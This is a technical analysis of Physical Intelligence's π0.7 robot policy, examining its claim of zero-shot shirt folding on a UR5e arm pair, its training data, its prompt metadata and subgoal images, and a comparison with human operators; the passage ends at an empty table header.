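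The choice between relative and absolute commands made a more consistent difference in the trials by Feng and colleagues. In either format, policies did better when they predicted changes from the current pose rather than absolute targets. The reference pose for those changes also mattered. If each command is a change from the one before, early errors carry through the rest of the chunk, and over 50 steps the total error can grow to about 32 times its original size in the worst case. Measuring every command from the pose at the start of the chunk, as π0.5 does, avoids that build-up.

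## What the model had and had not seen in training

Whether the folding experiment shows transfer depends mainly on whether π0.7's training data included any examples of the UR5e pair folding laundry. Physical Intelligence says it included none.

### Six kinds of data

The company combined material from six kinds of source:

- Demonstrations by operators on many robots, stationary and mobile, with one arm or two. The operators recorded them in labs, in rooms set up like homes, and in real homes. The company also kept poor demonstrations, including failures, which developers usually discard.
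- Attempts by earlier models, saved from test runs and practice.
- Human corrections, which operators made by taking over while a model was controlling the robot.
- Open robot datasets from other groups.
- First-person video of people doing tasks with their own hands.
- Web data and similar material, such as questions about images, exercises in locating objects, plain text and captioned video.

Only the first four contain robot movements.

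Some of the earlier attempts come from π\*0.6, the variant that practised its tasks. A person marked each of its attempts as a success or a failure (Physical Intelligence, 2025). Such recordings show situations that skilled operators rarely get into, such as a sleeve bunched up under the shirt, and some show how to recover.

π0.7 therefore learned to fold partly from a laundry specialist. To see how much such recordings helped, Physical Intelligence trained another version without any attempts from test runs. It did worse at laundry, box building and espresso, and the largest difference was in the number of successes per hour. The company did not repeat this comparison with folding on the UR5e pair.

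### How much data there was

Physical Intelligence published fairly detailed figures for π0's training data in 2024, but hardly any for π0.7's.

| | π0 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own robot data | about 10,000 hours | not published |
| Number of tasks | 68, broadly defined | not published |
| Data from one-armed robots | 106 million time steps | not published |
| Data from two-armed robots | 797 million time steps | not published |
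| Open datasets | 9.1% of the training mixture | not published |
| Share of each robot | shown in a chart | UR5e pair among the smallest |

The closest figure for the amount of training data behind π0.7 comes from the π\*0.6 paper, where Physical Intelligence mentions "tens of thousands of hours" of demonstrations. π0.7 came out five months later and also used recorded attempts, so it probably had at least as much data.

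Such gaps are common. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a large share of papers in the field either don't say how much training data they used or report it in units that readers can't compare. For example, one model's data may be counted in episodes and another's in hours. Of the models with totals in hours, LingBot-VLA used about 20,000 hours of robot data, and GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of first-person human video.

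For the folding experiment, the most important missing figure is how many hours of data from the UR5e pair π0.7 trained on. The pair supplied a small share of the data, but if that share were even 1% of 20,000 hours, it would be 200 hours. Physical Intelligence needed 100 hours or more of data to fine-tune π0 for its most complex tasks, so 200 hours would be ample for a network to learn how these arms move.

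The training data included plenty of laundry folding. The π0 paper gives it as an example of an overrepresented task. Physical Intelligence says that "most" of π0.7's folding data came from light stationary robots with two arms. The rest probably came from mobile robots, since π0's data already included both stationary and mobile robots folding clothes.

### What "no folding data" means

The company says it "did not collect any laundry folding data with the bimanual UR5e system", but the training data included plenty of folding by other robots. It also included first-person videos of people, though the company doesn't say whether any of them show folding.

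According to a footnote in the π0.7 paper, Physical Intelligence kept autonomous recordings from all its tests of generalisation out of the training data. The company reuses recordings of other test runs for training, and it compared π0.7 with earlier models in its transfer experiments. Without the exclusion, π0.7 could have trained on an earlier model's attempt to fold a shirt with the UR5e pair. The footnote does not cover the shirts that human operators folded on the UR5e pair for comparison, since those recordings aren't autonomous. They fall under the broader statement that the company collected no such data.

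Outsiders can't search the dataset, so they have to take the company's word for this. But the statement is specific, and the company could easily check it because it knows which robot made each recording and which task it assigned to the operator.

### Had UR arms handled cloth before?

The UR5e pair had almost certainly handled fabric in training. The backpack task gave the model examples of the same arms and grippers holding a soft object that changes shape. A backpack is easier to grip than a T-shirt, though, because its straps and edges are thicker and stick up from the table.

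Other UR arms may have supplied further examples. Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data from many labs, includes a Berkeley dataset recorded on the UR5, the UR5e's predecessor. TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets describes it as "UR5 performing cloth manipulation, pick place etc tasks". It does not appear to contradict the claim about π0.7, because none of the four tasks listed on the dataset's own page, *berkeley ur5*, involves folding. In the only task with a cloth, a single arm pushes a green cloth from the right side of the table to the left without gripping it. In the others, the arm moves a toy tiger between bowls, stacks cups and puts a bottle in a pot.

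It is unclear whether π0.7 trained on these recordings. π0 used part of Open X-Embodiment, but for π0.7 the company mentions open datasets and names only DROID. Even if π0.7 used the Berkeley data, the amount would be tiny. The catalogue lists 1,000 episodes, which at 250 steps each come to 250,000 steps, or about 0.03% of the number in the company's own data for π0.

The napkins in π0's training data are more relevant. One of π0's tasks was clearing a table, and Physical Intelligence gives "pick up the napkin" and "throw the napkin into the trash" as example steps. A single UR5e did this task in the company's tests of π0. The napkins were presumably paper, since they went in the trash, but picking one up still means closing two fingers on something thin and flexible that may be lying flat. If π0.7 also trained on such recordings, its training data included a UR5e doing something fairly similar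 to gripping a hem.

π0 also learned to fold towels, in a separate round of fine-tuning. The paper names the robot for some of the tasks in that round, such as stacking bowls with a UR5e, but not for the towels. Recordings of a single UR5e folding towels would not contradict the company's statement about the pair, but they would make the April result much less impressive. This seems unlikely to have happened, because Physical Intelligence says that π0.7's data for folding towels and T-shirts came from the smaller two-armed robot.

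None of this contradicts the company's claim that π0.7 had no data of the UR5e pair folding laundry. It rules out a stronger claim that readers might take from the announcement, that the model had never seen these arms handle anything like cloth. Refuting the company's claim would require finding recordings in the training data of the pair folding a garment or towel, perhaps under another label.

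### A different grip on the cloth

On the UR5e pair, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, while operators of the light robot often tilt the gripper. Physical Intelligence considers the vertical grip better suited to the larger arms and their positions. This is plausible because tilting the gripper leaves a thick arm less room above the table.

The change of grip is good evidence that π0.7 was not simply reproducing the path of the light robot's gripper, but weaker evidence that the new grip works better. The company shows the difference in pictures but doesn't report how many grips were vertical or how a tilted grip would have performed on the UR5e pair.

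Physical Intelligence says π0.7 discovered the vertical grip as a strategy, which taken literally means the model found a new way to hold cloth because it suited the arms. A more modest explanation is that π0.7 combined the light robot's sequence of folds with the way the UR5e pair usually picks things up in its other jobs.

π0.7's training favours the modest explanation. Its training data included no attempts to fold with the UR5e pair, so the model could not have tried several grips and kept the one that worked, or received feedback that a tilted grip fails on those arms. It could, however, have learned that the arms usually come down on objects from above.

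Operators of the UR5e pair probably gripped things from above most of the time, though the company doesn't publish the angles they used. The pair's known jobs involve flat lids and open containers on a table, which are easy to pick up that way. The Berkeley recordings would have encouraged the same habit if the gripper started out pointing down, since three of the four tasks require it to move but not to turn.

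Joining the two skills would still be an achievement, because a hem is much harder to grip than a lid and the two robots' arms reach the shirt from different directions. Simply combining the light robot's fold with the UR5e's grip would probably have failed.

The combination may also have happened partly outside the policy. In its best folding runs, π0.7 also received predicted images of the scene, which Physical Intelligence says suggest suitable grips for the target robot. If the images showed the UR5e's gripper pointing straight down, the policy may just have followed them. The company also ran folding trials without the images, so it could check whether the grip was vertical in those too.

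### Tests that could separate the two explanations

To test the explanations properly, the company would have to change how the UR5e pair grips objects in the training data. Operators could record the pair's other jobs again, tilting the gripper wherever possible, and the company could train a second model with these recordings in place of the originals. If π0.7 combines a fold from one robot with the grip used on the other, the second model should also tilt the gripper on the shirt, even if it drops the cloth more often. If the model can infer which grip suits the arms, it should still bring the gripper straight down.

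That would take a lot of work, because it requires new demonstrations on a robot that is hard to steer and another full round of training. Measuring the angle of the gripper in the existing recordings would take much less. If the UR5e pair almost never gripped anything vertically in training, copying its usual grip can't explain the vertical grip on the shirt. If it often gripped things vertically, the measurement would be less informative, because a model that could find the best grip for the task might have produced the same one.

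The human trials provide another easy check, because the operators were also new to folding with the UR5e pair. If they too switched to a vertical grip, the shape and position of the arms probably make it the obvious choice. If they kept tilting the gripper, π0.7 used a grip that experienced people did not think of at first.

The company could also record a job only on the light robot and then test it on the UR5e pair, choosing one where gripping from above is impossible, such as taking a towel from under a low shelf. A model that kept to its usual UR5e grip from above would tend to hit the shelf. Tilting the gripper instead would show that the model can depart from that grip, although it might do so by copying the light robot's.

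### Removing the most varied data

If π0.7 combines skills from different recordings, more varied recordings should give it more to combine. Physical Intelligence tested this by training three versions of the model. One was trained on all the data, one without the 20% with the most varied tasks, and one without a random 20%. The last two had the same amount of data, so a difference between them could not be due to quantity.

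The researchers tested the three versions on some of the short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones with a cloth and spinning a desk fan. The version without the most varied data did significantly worse than the other two on every task tested. Removing a random fifth of the data reduced performance much less.

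This supports the idea that variety helps with new tasks, but it doesn't show why. A varied fifth of the data probably contains more of the rare recordings that resemble a test task, such as a robot wiping some other object. Removing it may have hurt performance mainly because those recordings were gone, not because the model became worse at combining skills in general. The company doesn't explain how it ranked its data by variety, and acknowledges that such large datasets are hard to divide cleanly.

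The experiment also did not measure folding on the UR5e pair. The laundry recordings are numerous and cover much the same task, so most of them probably remained in all three versions. The UR5e pair's recordings could have been in either part. To find out what the folding depended on, the company would have to remove more specific data, such as the backpack task or all recordings of the UR5e pair, and test the model on folding shirts.

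*FoldNet++* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, using synthetic demonstrations of T-shirt folding. The researchers added robots to the training data in a fixed order: Galbot, AgileX, Franka, UR5e, xArm and ARX. Each contributed 20,000 episodes, so they knew exactly how much folding data the model had from each robot. After training on the first five, the model could fold to some extent on a robot it had not trained on. Training on several robots first also reduced the number of demonstrations needed from a new robot, from 20,000 to about 5,000.

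Adding a robot in this experiment also adds data, so the main comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The researchers examine that question separately. In *FoldNet++*, this first stage of training includes no data from the robot treated as new, whereas π0.7's training data included the UR5e pair doing other jobs. That difference may be one reason π0.7 needed no folding demonstrations on its target robot, but its training data was also far more varied.

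### When is a task really new?

Physical Intelligence admits that the problem raised by the French press and the desk fan applies to its own experiments. Its dataset is so large and varied that the company can't say for certain which tasks π0.7 has "seen" and which are "unseen". A skill that nobody deliberately recorded may still be in the data under another label or as a small part of another task.

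After π0.7 managed to use an air fryer, the company's staff searched at length for related examples in the training data. They found two of their own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as data from DROID, which other groups had recorded with Franka arms. In the DROID example, according to BusinessGhana, the robot put a plastic bottle into the fryer. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, said it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from".

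Physical Intelligence accepts that π0.7 may mainly be "remixing" skills from other situations. It replies that compositional generalisation means combining familiar parts to do something the model has not done before. The company argues that users will see little practical difference between an entirely new behaviour and a new combination, as long as nobody has to collect more data for it.

This answer is reasonable if the goal is only to fold the shirt, but less satisfactory for predicting what the model will be able to do next. If π0.7 needs the right parts, its success on a new job depends on whether the training data contains them, and even the company's own researchers have trouble finding that out. Shi also said it is hard to predict where the model will succeed or fail.

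The uncertainty is smaller for folding than for the air fryer. To establish that π0.7 had never seen anything like an air fryer in use, the company would have to search every kitchen scene in its data for a few relevant seconds. Folding a shirt takes two arms, a garment and several deliberate steps, so an operator of the UR5e pair is unlikely to have done it by accident while packing a backpack. The pair may have straightened or doubled over a piece of fabric at some point, but this would have taught the model only a small part of the task.

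Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks it has seen. For new tasks, and for familiar tasks on a robot with no training data for them, it typically succeeds in 60% to 80% of attempts. Shirt folding on the UR5e pair had a success rate of 80%, the top of that range.

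## The prompt: quality labels and predicted images

π0.7 learned to fold shirts from a mixture of careful demonstrations, slow ones and outright failures. A policy that imitated them all alike would often fold badly. Physical Intelligence avoids this by describing each attempt in the prompt during training, then asking for a fast and flawless one when the robot works. The company's earlier models received only a short text naming the task.

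### What the prompt contains

| Part | Content | How often training omits it | Setting on a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole job | No rate published | The job to do |
| Subtask | The current step | 30% of examples with subgoal images | From a second policy or a person |
| Speed | Length of the attempt in time steps, to the nearest 500 | 15% with all metadata, plus 5% separately | Faster than most recordings |
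| Quality | Score from 1 to 5 | Same as speed | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this segment | Same as speed | False |
| Control mode | Joint angles or gripper positions | Never | Chosen for each task |
| Subgoal images | Up to three views of the scene a few seconds ahead | 75% | Optional |

The episode metadata records speed, quality and mistakes. Software can determine speed from a recording's length, but people have to score the quality and mark mistakes, such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask.

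Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that π0.7 can work with whichever parts a user supplies. If the omissions are independent, about 73% of examples have all three metadata labels (0.85 × 0.95³). 7.5% of examples have subgoal images but no subtask (0.25 × 0.30), so the policy has to infer the current step from the images.

For the UR5e pair folding a shirt, the text could look like this. It is an illustration in the format of the company's vegetable-peeling example, and the subtask and speed are invented:

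> Task: fold the T-shirt. Subtask: fold in the left sleeve. Speed: 3000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false. Control Mode: joint.

The model takes the camera views and any subgoal images as input along with the text. Physical Intelligence lists subgoal images and metadata as the prompts for this task, so it may have left out the subtask line and used the images to show the step.

The speed label is hard to set for the UR5e pair. If it counts each robot's own commands, 3,000 steps last 60 seconds on the light robot but 150 seconds on the UR5e pair. The company normally sets the label to the 15th percentile of a task's recorded lengths, so only 15% of the recordings are shorter. It had no recordings of the UR5e pair folding, so it could not calculate that percentile for them. If the company reused the light robot's value, then under that count the label corresponded to folding at two fifths of the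 light robot's speed, which may have suited such heavy arms.

### How labels make poor attempts useful

Suppose operators straightened the hem before the last fold in 60% of the recordings. Flow matching reproduces the mixture of behaviors in its training data, so a policy trained without labels would also straighten the hem about 60% of the time. Suppose also that operators did this in 95% of the attempts labeled quality 5, but in only 20% of those labeled quality 2. A policy trained with the labels can learn the two habits separately, and a prompt with "Quality: 5" selects the better one.

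The model still learns about awkward situations from the poor attempts, because they adjust the same weights. The mistake label also keeps the good parts of a bad attempt useful for training. If an operator folds both sleeves neatly and then drops the hem, only the segment with the drop needs the label.

Physical Intelligence tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts from a laundry basket. It ranked the operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then trained two new models, one with metadata and one without, on each of the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. The models with metadata kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Without metadata, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse.

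The larger portions contain more data but also worse data, so comparing the four models in either series can't separate the two effects. The comparison within each pair is cleaner because both models trained on the same recordings. The labels therefore did make the weaker recordings useful, at least for laundry on robots with laundry data. On the two UR5e arms, asking for a top-quality fold was itself a new combination. The model had learned from other robots what a quality of 5 means for shirts, and from other jobs what it means on these arms.

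In a second comparison, the company removed the metadata from π0.7 itself and tested it on laundry, espresso and box building. Performance fell on all of them, most clearly in successes per hour. This is partly to be expected, because a model without a speed label can't be prompted for a fast attempt.

### Learning from the specialists

Labels also let π0.7 learn the skills of the π\*0.6 specialists, which already used a simpler label. Their training method, Recap, first trains a value function, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going. An action has a positive advantage if it leads to a better result than this estimate. The policy then trains on all the actions, each labeled by whether its advantage was positive, and the robot runs with the label set to positive. *ExToken* (2026) explains that this lets the policy learn from demonstrations and its own flawed attempts without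 the more complicated calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning.

π0.7 trained on the specialists' attempts, with metadata replacing the advantage label. Physical Intelligence calls this distillation, a term for training one model on the behaviour of another. The single model matched the specialists' success rates and completed more successful attempts per hour than they did in box building and in the harder laundry test, which includes button-up shirts.

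π0.7 could outperform the specialist it copied because a specialist's attempts vary in speed, and π0.7's prompt specifies the speed of the fastest 15% or so. The company suggests that the extra situations in the other data may also have helped.

### Strengthening the labels with guidance

A policy can take too little notice of a label. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, exaggerates its effect. The software calculates each step of flow matching twice, once with the full prompt and once without the part to be emphasised, and moves further in the direction in which they differ. Physical Intelligence gives the formula as

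∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) + β [∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C_uncond)]

Here a is the action chunk, o the observations, C the full prompt, and C_uncond the prompt without the chosen part. The gradient ∇ₐ log π is the direction of change that makes the chunk more probable. The weight β sets the strength of the guidance, and at β = 0 the model uses only the ordinary prompt.

The same rule applies to v, the direction the action expert outputs. If, for one number in the chunk, v is 2.0 with the metadata and 1.6 without it, a weight of 1.7 gives 2.0 + 1.7 × (2.0 − 1.6) = 2.68.

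In terms of probability, guidance roughly multiplies the chance of each movement by

[π(a | o, C) / π(a | o, C_uncond)]^β

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Imagine that a firm pinch makes up 60% of the grips in top-quality attempts but 40% of grips overall, and that a loose pinch accounts for the rest. With β = 1.7, the share of firm pinches rises from 60% to about 86%.

Guidance depends on the metadata having been randomly omitted from 15% of the training examples. π0.7 learned from those examples to act without metadata, so the second calculation gives a sensible result.

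π0.7 uses guidance on the metadata to improve difficult manual tasks, with weights of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. In its paper on the specialists, Physical Intelligence warned that high weights can push movements to the extremes of what the policy has learned and make the robot aggressive. Extreme commands would be a particular problem for the UR5e pair, whose heavy arms already lag behind their targets. The company does not specify which weight, if any, it used to fold shirts on that robot.

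### Why an image makes the movement easier to predict

Subgoal images show details that an instruction like "Fold in the left sleeve" leaves out, such as where the fingers should pinch and how far across the shirt the sleeve should go. The front view mainly shows where the cloth should end up, and the wrist views show how the fingers should hold it.

With a subgoal image, the policy only has to find the movement that leads from the present view to the future one, which roboticists call an inverse dynamics problem. If the gripper is above the hem now and holds the hem over the collar in the subgoal image, few sensible movements connect the two. Physical Intelligence found that π0.7 trained significantly faster with subgoal images and therefore included them in only a quarter of the examples. Including them in every example would have done little to teach the policy to act on text alone.

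The approach splits the task into two parts:

p(a | o, ℓ) ≈ Σ_g p(g | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, g)

In the formula, ℓ is the text instruction and g is the subgoal image. The first factor is the probability of an image given the current views and the instruction, and the second is the probability of a movement given that image. The sum covers all possible images, although the robot uses only one set of images at a time. The formula is approximate because π0.7 can still use the text directly.

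This split should help with transfer because a half-folded shirt looks much the same whichever robot folds it. An image generator can learn what it looks like from the light robot or even from people, and only the second factor depends on the arms.

Researchers had been giving robots imagined goal images since at least 2018. Black, Nakamoto and colleagues introduced the version that π0.7 builds on in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), and three of them later worked on π0.7. Their system, SuSIE, started from an existing model that edits photographs according to a text instruction. They trained it further on videos of robots and people, so that it turned a photo of a robot's workspace into an image of the same scene a little later. A separate policy then moved the arm to match that image, and the two steps alternated until the task was done.

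Black and colleagues compared SuSIE with a similar policy that received a real photo of the finished task. With a toy bell pepper, which was light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper, SuSIE succeeded in 50% of attempts and the other policy in 5%. SuSIE's generated images helped more because they showed intermediate stages, such as the gripper closing around the pepper, while the photo showed only the pepper in its container. The gap was much smaller in two other scenes, at 87% to 83% and 88% to 78%. The rates for single tasks are all multiples of ten percentage points, which suggests about ten attempts at each, so only the difference with the pepper is convincing.

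### How the world model generates an image

π0.7's image generator starts from BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance that can answer questions about images as well as generate and edit them. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, describe two networks of about 7 billion weights each, one for understanding and one for generation. Each token passes through only one of them, but the two exchange information at every layer. BAGEL trained on text, captioned images, web pages and video, and it could already predict future frames before anyone adapted it to robots.

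Physical Intelligence further trained the image-prediction model using some of its robot recordings and first-person videos of people, divided into labelled subtasks. Each example pairs the camera views at some moment in a subtask with the views at its end. The labels had to mark the end of each subtask accurately because poor timing noticeably worsened the predicted images. The company also mixed in public image-editing and video datasets to help the model retain its general knowledge.

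While the robot works, the model receives the front view, both wrist views, the subtask and the desired metadata. One encoder extracts what the views contain, such as a sleeve or a gripper, and passes this to the understanding network. A second encoder preserves fine visual detail for the generation network. The generation network then turns random noise into three new images in 25 steps of flow matching, which π0.7 also uses to generate movements. It applies guidance to both the text and the current views to keep the images close to the instruction and the scene.

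The whole process takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, which are data-centre graphics chips, even after the company reduced the precision of the large calculations to 8 bits to speed it up. π0.7 itself needs only one H100.

The world model used with π0.7 generates an image of the view after the subtask has succeeded. Many world models predict what will happen if the robot makes a particular movement, but this one doesn't take movements as input, so it can't predict that a planned grasp will fail.

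### One fold, second by second

The company's run-time procedure generates new images when the subtask changes, or when four seconds have passed since the last set. The following table applies this to the UR5e pair, with an invented duration for the first sleeve:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1.25 s | The subtask is to fold in the left sleeve. The world model starts on the first images. |
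| 0 s | The images are ready. π0.7 computes its first chunk and the arms start to move. |
| 0–4 s | π0.7 computes a new chunk after every 15 or 25 commands, with new camera views and the same subgoal images. |
| 4 s | The world model starts on a second set, based on the current views. The arms keep moving. |
| 5.25 s | The second set is ready, and the next chunk uses it. |
| 8 s | The sleeve lies flat. The subtask changes to the right sleeve, and the world model starts on a third set. |
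| 9.25 s | Images of the folded right sleeve are ready. |

A person can give the subtasks, or a separate policy with the same design as π0.7 can choose them. That policy runs independently of the image generator, and π0.7 always uses the latest subtask and images available.

By the time the second set of predicted images arrives, the first is based on views that are 6.5 seconds old. An old predicted image is less of a problem than an old camera image, because a picture of a folded sleeve is still a useful target if the sleeve slips halfway through.

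The text and images can conflict when the subtask changes. Between 8 and 9.25 seconds, the text may refer to the right sleeve while the images still show the left one. The left sleeve is already folded, so the images could cause the arms to stay where they are. This should rarely ruin a fold, but it could add a pause of about a second to each step.

### Do the images supply "visual analogies"?

π0.7 scored higher on folding with the UR5e pair when it received generated images. Physical Intelligence explains this by saying that the world model can construct "visual analogies" between the two robots. In other words, a model that has seen light arms fold a sleeve can picture UR5e arms at the same stage, with a grip that suits them.

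This is plausible because the world model starts from a view that already contains the UR5e arms, and an image editor tends to keep what the instruction does not ask it to change. The predicted image should show the same heavy arms in a new position. SuSIE provides some evidence that image models can learn from other bodies. When Black and colleagues added videos of human hands to the robot data used to train the image model, the robot's success rate rose from 30% to 50% in one unfamiliar scene and from 80% to 88% in another.

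But the images could also have helped simply by showing which sleeve to fold and how far, which would be useful even if the light robot were doing the folding. π0.7 also benefits from images in tests that involve no change of robot. They were critical when it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite direction, and they helped with unusual instructions such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup. They made little difference to short new tasks like spinning a desk fan, where the text instruction is probably enough.

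The published folding comparison only tests the robot with all the images or with none, so the claim about analogies between robots remains a reasonable guess. To separate the explanations, the company could measure how much the images improve folding on the light robot. If they help just as much there, analogies are not needed to explain the gain. The company could also blank out the arms in the generated images and leave only the shirt. If the UR5e pair then folded just as well, the useful information would be the shape of the cloth rather than the grip.

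### When the image is wrong

Black and colleagues found that their policy coped fairly well when the image model mistakenly added objects to the background, which suggested that the policy mainly used the positions of the gripper and the target object. An error in either position would be more serious. If the image shows the fingers closing 3 cm inside the hem, the policy may well aim for that point.

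An image can also look realistic but show a pose the robot can't reach. SuSIE trained its image model and policy separately, so the image model had no information about what the policy could do. π0.7's world model is also a separate network, so it might show the UR5e gripper at the tilted angle that operators use on the light robot, where the UR5e's thicker arm would hit the table.

Physical Intelligence reduces these risks in training. When π0.7 trains with real future images, a quarter of them come from the end of the subtask and the rest from a random moment in the next four seconds, so the policy learns to handle targets that vary in how far ahead they are. Many other examples pair images from the world model with the movements the robot actually made. The policy can learn from these to rely more on the camera views and the text when a generated image is misleading.

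The four-second limit also helps. Each new set starts from real camera views, so errors in one set do not pass directly into the next. But a misleading image can stay in the prompt for 5.25 seconds, long enough for a UR5e to grasp the wrong part of a shirt and lift it. The company doesn't report how often the images were wrong during folding, or how π0.7 behaved when they were. Deliberately giving it an image of the wrong sleeve would be a simple way to test its response.

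### Other policies that predict images

Several groups developed similar systems in 2026. *ForeAct* also gives a VLA a predicted image and a subtask, and uses a vision-language model to check the robot's progress. *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* suggests a possible improvement. Its model, PsiBorg, first estimates how far in the future a goal image lies and then uses that estimate to predict the movement, which worked much better than using the image alone. π0.7's prompt does not state how far ahead a subgoal image is, although the policy may be able to infer it from the speed label and how much the scene changes.

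A more radical approach, the world action model, combines the policy and the image generator. It predicts future video and the robot's movements together, usually after training on large amounts of ordinary video. In 2023, Black and colleagues generated single images instead, and their tests supported that choice. A system that generated a whole video and derived movements from it produced inconsistent frames and succeeded no more than 5% of the time in any of the three real scenes.

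Video models have since become much better. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports these results on RoboLab, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks:

| Model | Type | Weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
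| Cosmos 3 Edge | World action model | 4 billion | 22.9% |

The two best models predict video, but so do the two that did worse than π0.5. Predicting video therefore does not guarantee a better policy. The models also differ in size and training data.

Predicting video used to make a policy slow. On the same type of chip, Cosmos 3 Nano needed about 4.7 times as much computing time as π0.5 for each second of movement. Black Forest Labs released a faster version of its model that needs less computing time than π0.5 and still succeeded in 38.3% of attempts.

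*Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose whether the model predicts future images, 3D shapes and the identity of objects along with the movements, or only the movements when speed matters more. Randomly omitting parts in training makes this possible, as it does for π0.7. On real tasks with two arms, the full version did up to two to six times as well as the strongest competing policies.

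Predicting images and movements together could keep a world model from producing grips the policy can't perform. It might also make transfer between robots harder, because the part that predicts what a folded shirt looks like is no longer separate from the part that controls a particular pair of arms. Black Forest Labs fine-tunes its model for each target robot, whereas π0.7 folded laundry on the UR5e pair without such fine-tuning.

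## The folding trials and the comparison with human operators

The 80% success rate comes from a fairly narrow task. In each trial, the two UR5e arms started with one T-shirt spread flat on the table and had to fold it three times. For comparison, Physical Intelligence gave the same task to ten of its most experienced operators.

### One shirt, three folds

Each attempt could earn up to six points:

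| Part | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| First fold | 1 | Both arms grasp the cloth, and the folded edge lands within 5 inches (12.7 cm) of the intended fold |
| Second fold | 1 | Same as the first |
| Final fold | 1 | The right arm completes it, again within 5 inches |
| Quality | 0 to 3 | A rating of the finished shirt against a chart |

An attempt counts as a success only if it earns all six points. Task progress gives partial credit. If the robot makes all three folds and gets a quality score of 2, it earns five of the six points, or 83% progress, but the attempt is still a failure.

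The 5-inch tolerance is generous. It is roughly a quarter of the width of an ordinary T-shirt, so a shirt can earn all three folding points and still look crooked. Success also requires the top quality score, a 3, so the strictness of the 80% success rate depends mainly on the chart. The company's written rubric doesn't describe what a shirt needs for a 3.

In the company's usual laundry tests, the robot has to take a crumpled garment out of a basket, spread it out, fold it and stack it on the other laundry. The UR5e trials left out the spreading and the stacking, so they don't show whether the pair of arms could work through a basket of laundry, and their 80% success rate is not comparable with those of π0.7 or the specialists on the full task.

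Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) reports how well a robot folds T-shirts when its training data is recorded on the same kind of robot. The team collected about 131 hours of demonstrations on eight two-armed set-ups, and the trained robot folded a random T-shirt in 90% of attempts. At the North American estimate of $290 per usable hour, that much data would cost about $38,000 in labour. The gap between this 90% and π0.7's 80% does not measure what π0.7 lost by switching robots, because the arms, the scoring and the starting state of the shirts all differed.

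### π0.7 and the earlier models

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 on folding shirts and towels with the pair of UR5e arms, along with π0.7 (GC), the version with generated subgoal images. On both tasks π0.7 (GC) did best, followed by π0.7 and then the two earlier models.

When folding shirts, π0.7 (GC) reached 85.6% task progress and an 80% success rate, the only exact scores the company gives. Its announcement and the main part of its paper attribute these results to π0.7 without the GC label, but the chart comparing the model with people includes it. The policy that achieved the 80% success rate was therefore using a separate image generator. The company calls the improvement from the images significant but doesn't describe a statistical test.

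Less is known about the towels. The company's list of scoring rules has no entry for them, and the operators folded only shirts.

### Ten experienced operators

The failures behind an 80% success rate could come from the policy or the robot. Even a perfect policy might occasionally drop a shirt with such heavy arms and imprecise grippers. Having skilled people steer the same arms gives some idea of what the hardware allows.

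Physical Intelligence chose ten operators from the top 2% of its operators by hours of experience. They averaged about 375 hours across all the company's robots, or a little over nine full-time weeks. All of them had used the light two-armed robot extensively. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, they had also collected the folding data on that robot, so π0.7 was compared with some of the people whose movements it had learned from.

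None of the ten had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair before. The company presents this as the human equivalent of a zero-shot test, which is reasonable because π0.7 had also learned the task only on the light robot. It is less clear how well the operators knew the UR5e pair from other tasks. The company charts their hours on it separately but states an average only for all robots combined. π0.7 had trained on other tasks with these arms, so operators who had barely used them would have started at a disadvantage.

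Each operator made three attempts, with no practice or warm-up before the first. The shirt started flat, and the time limit and scoring were the same as for π0.7. The company told the operators to aim for success.

| | Operators | π0.7 (GC) |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Success rate | 80.6% | 80% |
| Reported trials | 30 | Not stated |

### π0.7's failures were worse

The two success rates are almost identical, but the operators scored 5.3 percentage points higher on task progress. The difference must come from the failed attempts, because every successful attempt gets full marks.

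If task progress is the average score out of six, then

progress = success rate × 100% + failure rate × f

where f is the average progress in a failed attempt. For π0.7 (GC), 85.6 = 80 + 0.2f, so f is 28%, or about 1.7 points out of six. For the operators, 90.9 = 80.6 + 0.194f, so f is about 53%, or 3.2 points.

An attempt with all three folds earns at least three points, however untidy the result. π0.7's failures averaged 1.7 points, so at least four in ten of them were missing a fold. The operators' failures could all have been fully folded but untidy shirts, although their average doesn't prove it. A missed fold takes more work to fix, because the shirt has to be folded again rather than straightened at one edge.

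The operators may have been better at recovering from a bad start, for example by straightening the cloth after a poor grasp. But they had only about six failures in total, and π0.7 probably had no more than that, so one especially bad attempt could account for much of the gap.

Physical Intelligence says in its announcement that π0.7's success rate "matches" that of the operators, and it says the same about task progress in a figure caption in the paper. The scores support the claim about success much better than the one about progress.

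### How many shirts did π0.7 fold?

Physical Intelligence doesn't say in its paper how many trials the 80% is based on. If the judges gave whole points and exactly 80% of the attempts succeeded, the two percentages rule out some numbers of trials. Ten trials, for example, have 60 points available. A total of 51 would be 85.0% and 52 would be 86.7%, so no result from ten trials rounds to 85.6%.

| Trials | Successes | Closest possible progress | Fits 85.6%? | 95% interval for the success rate |
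|---|---|---|---|---|
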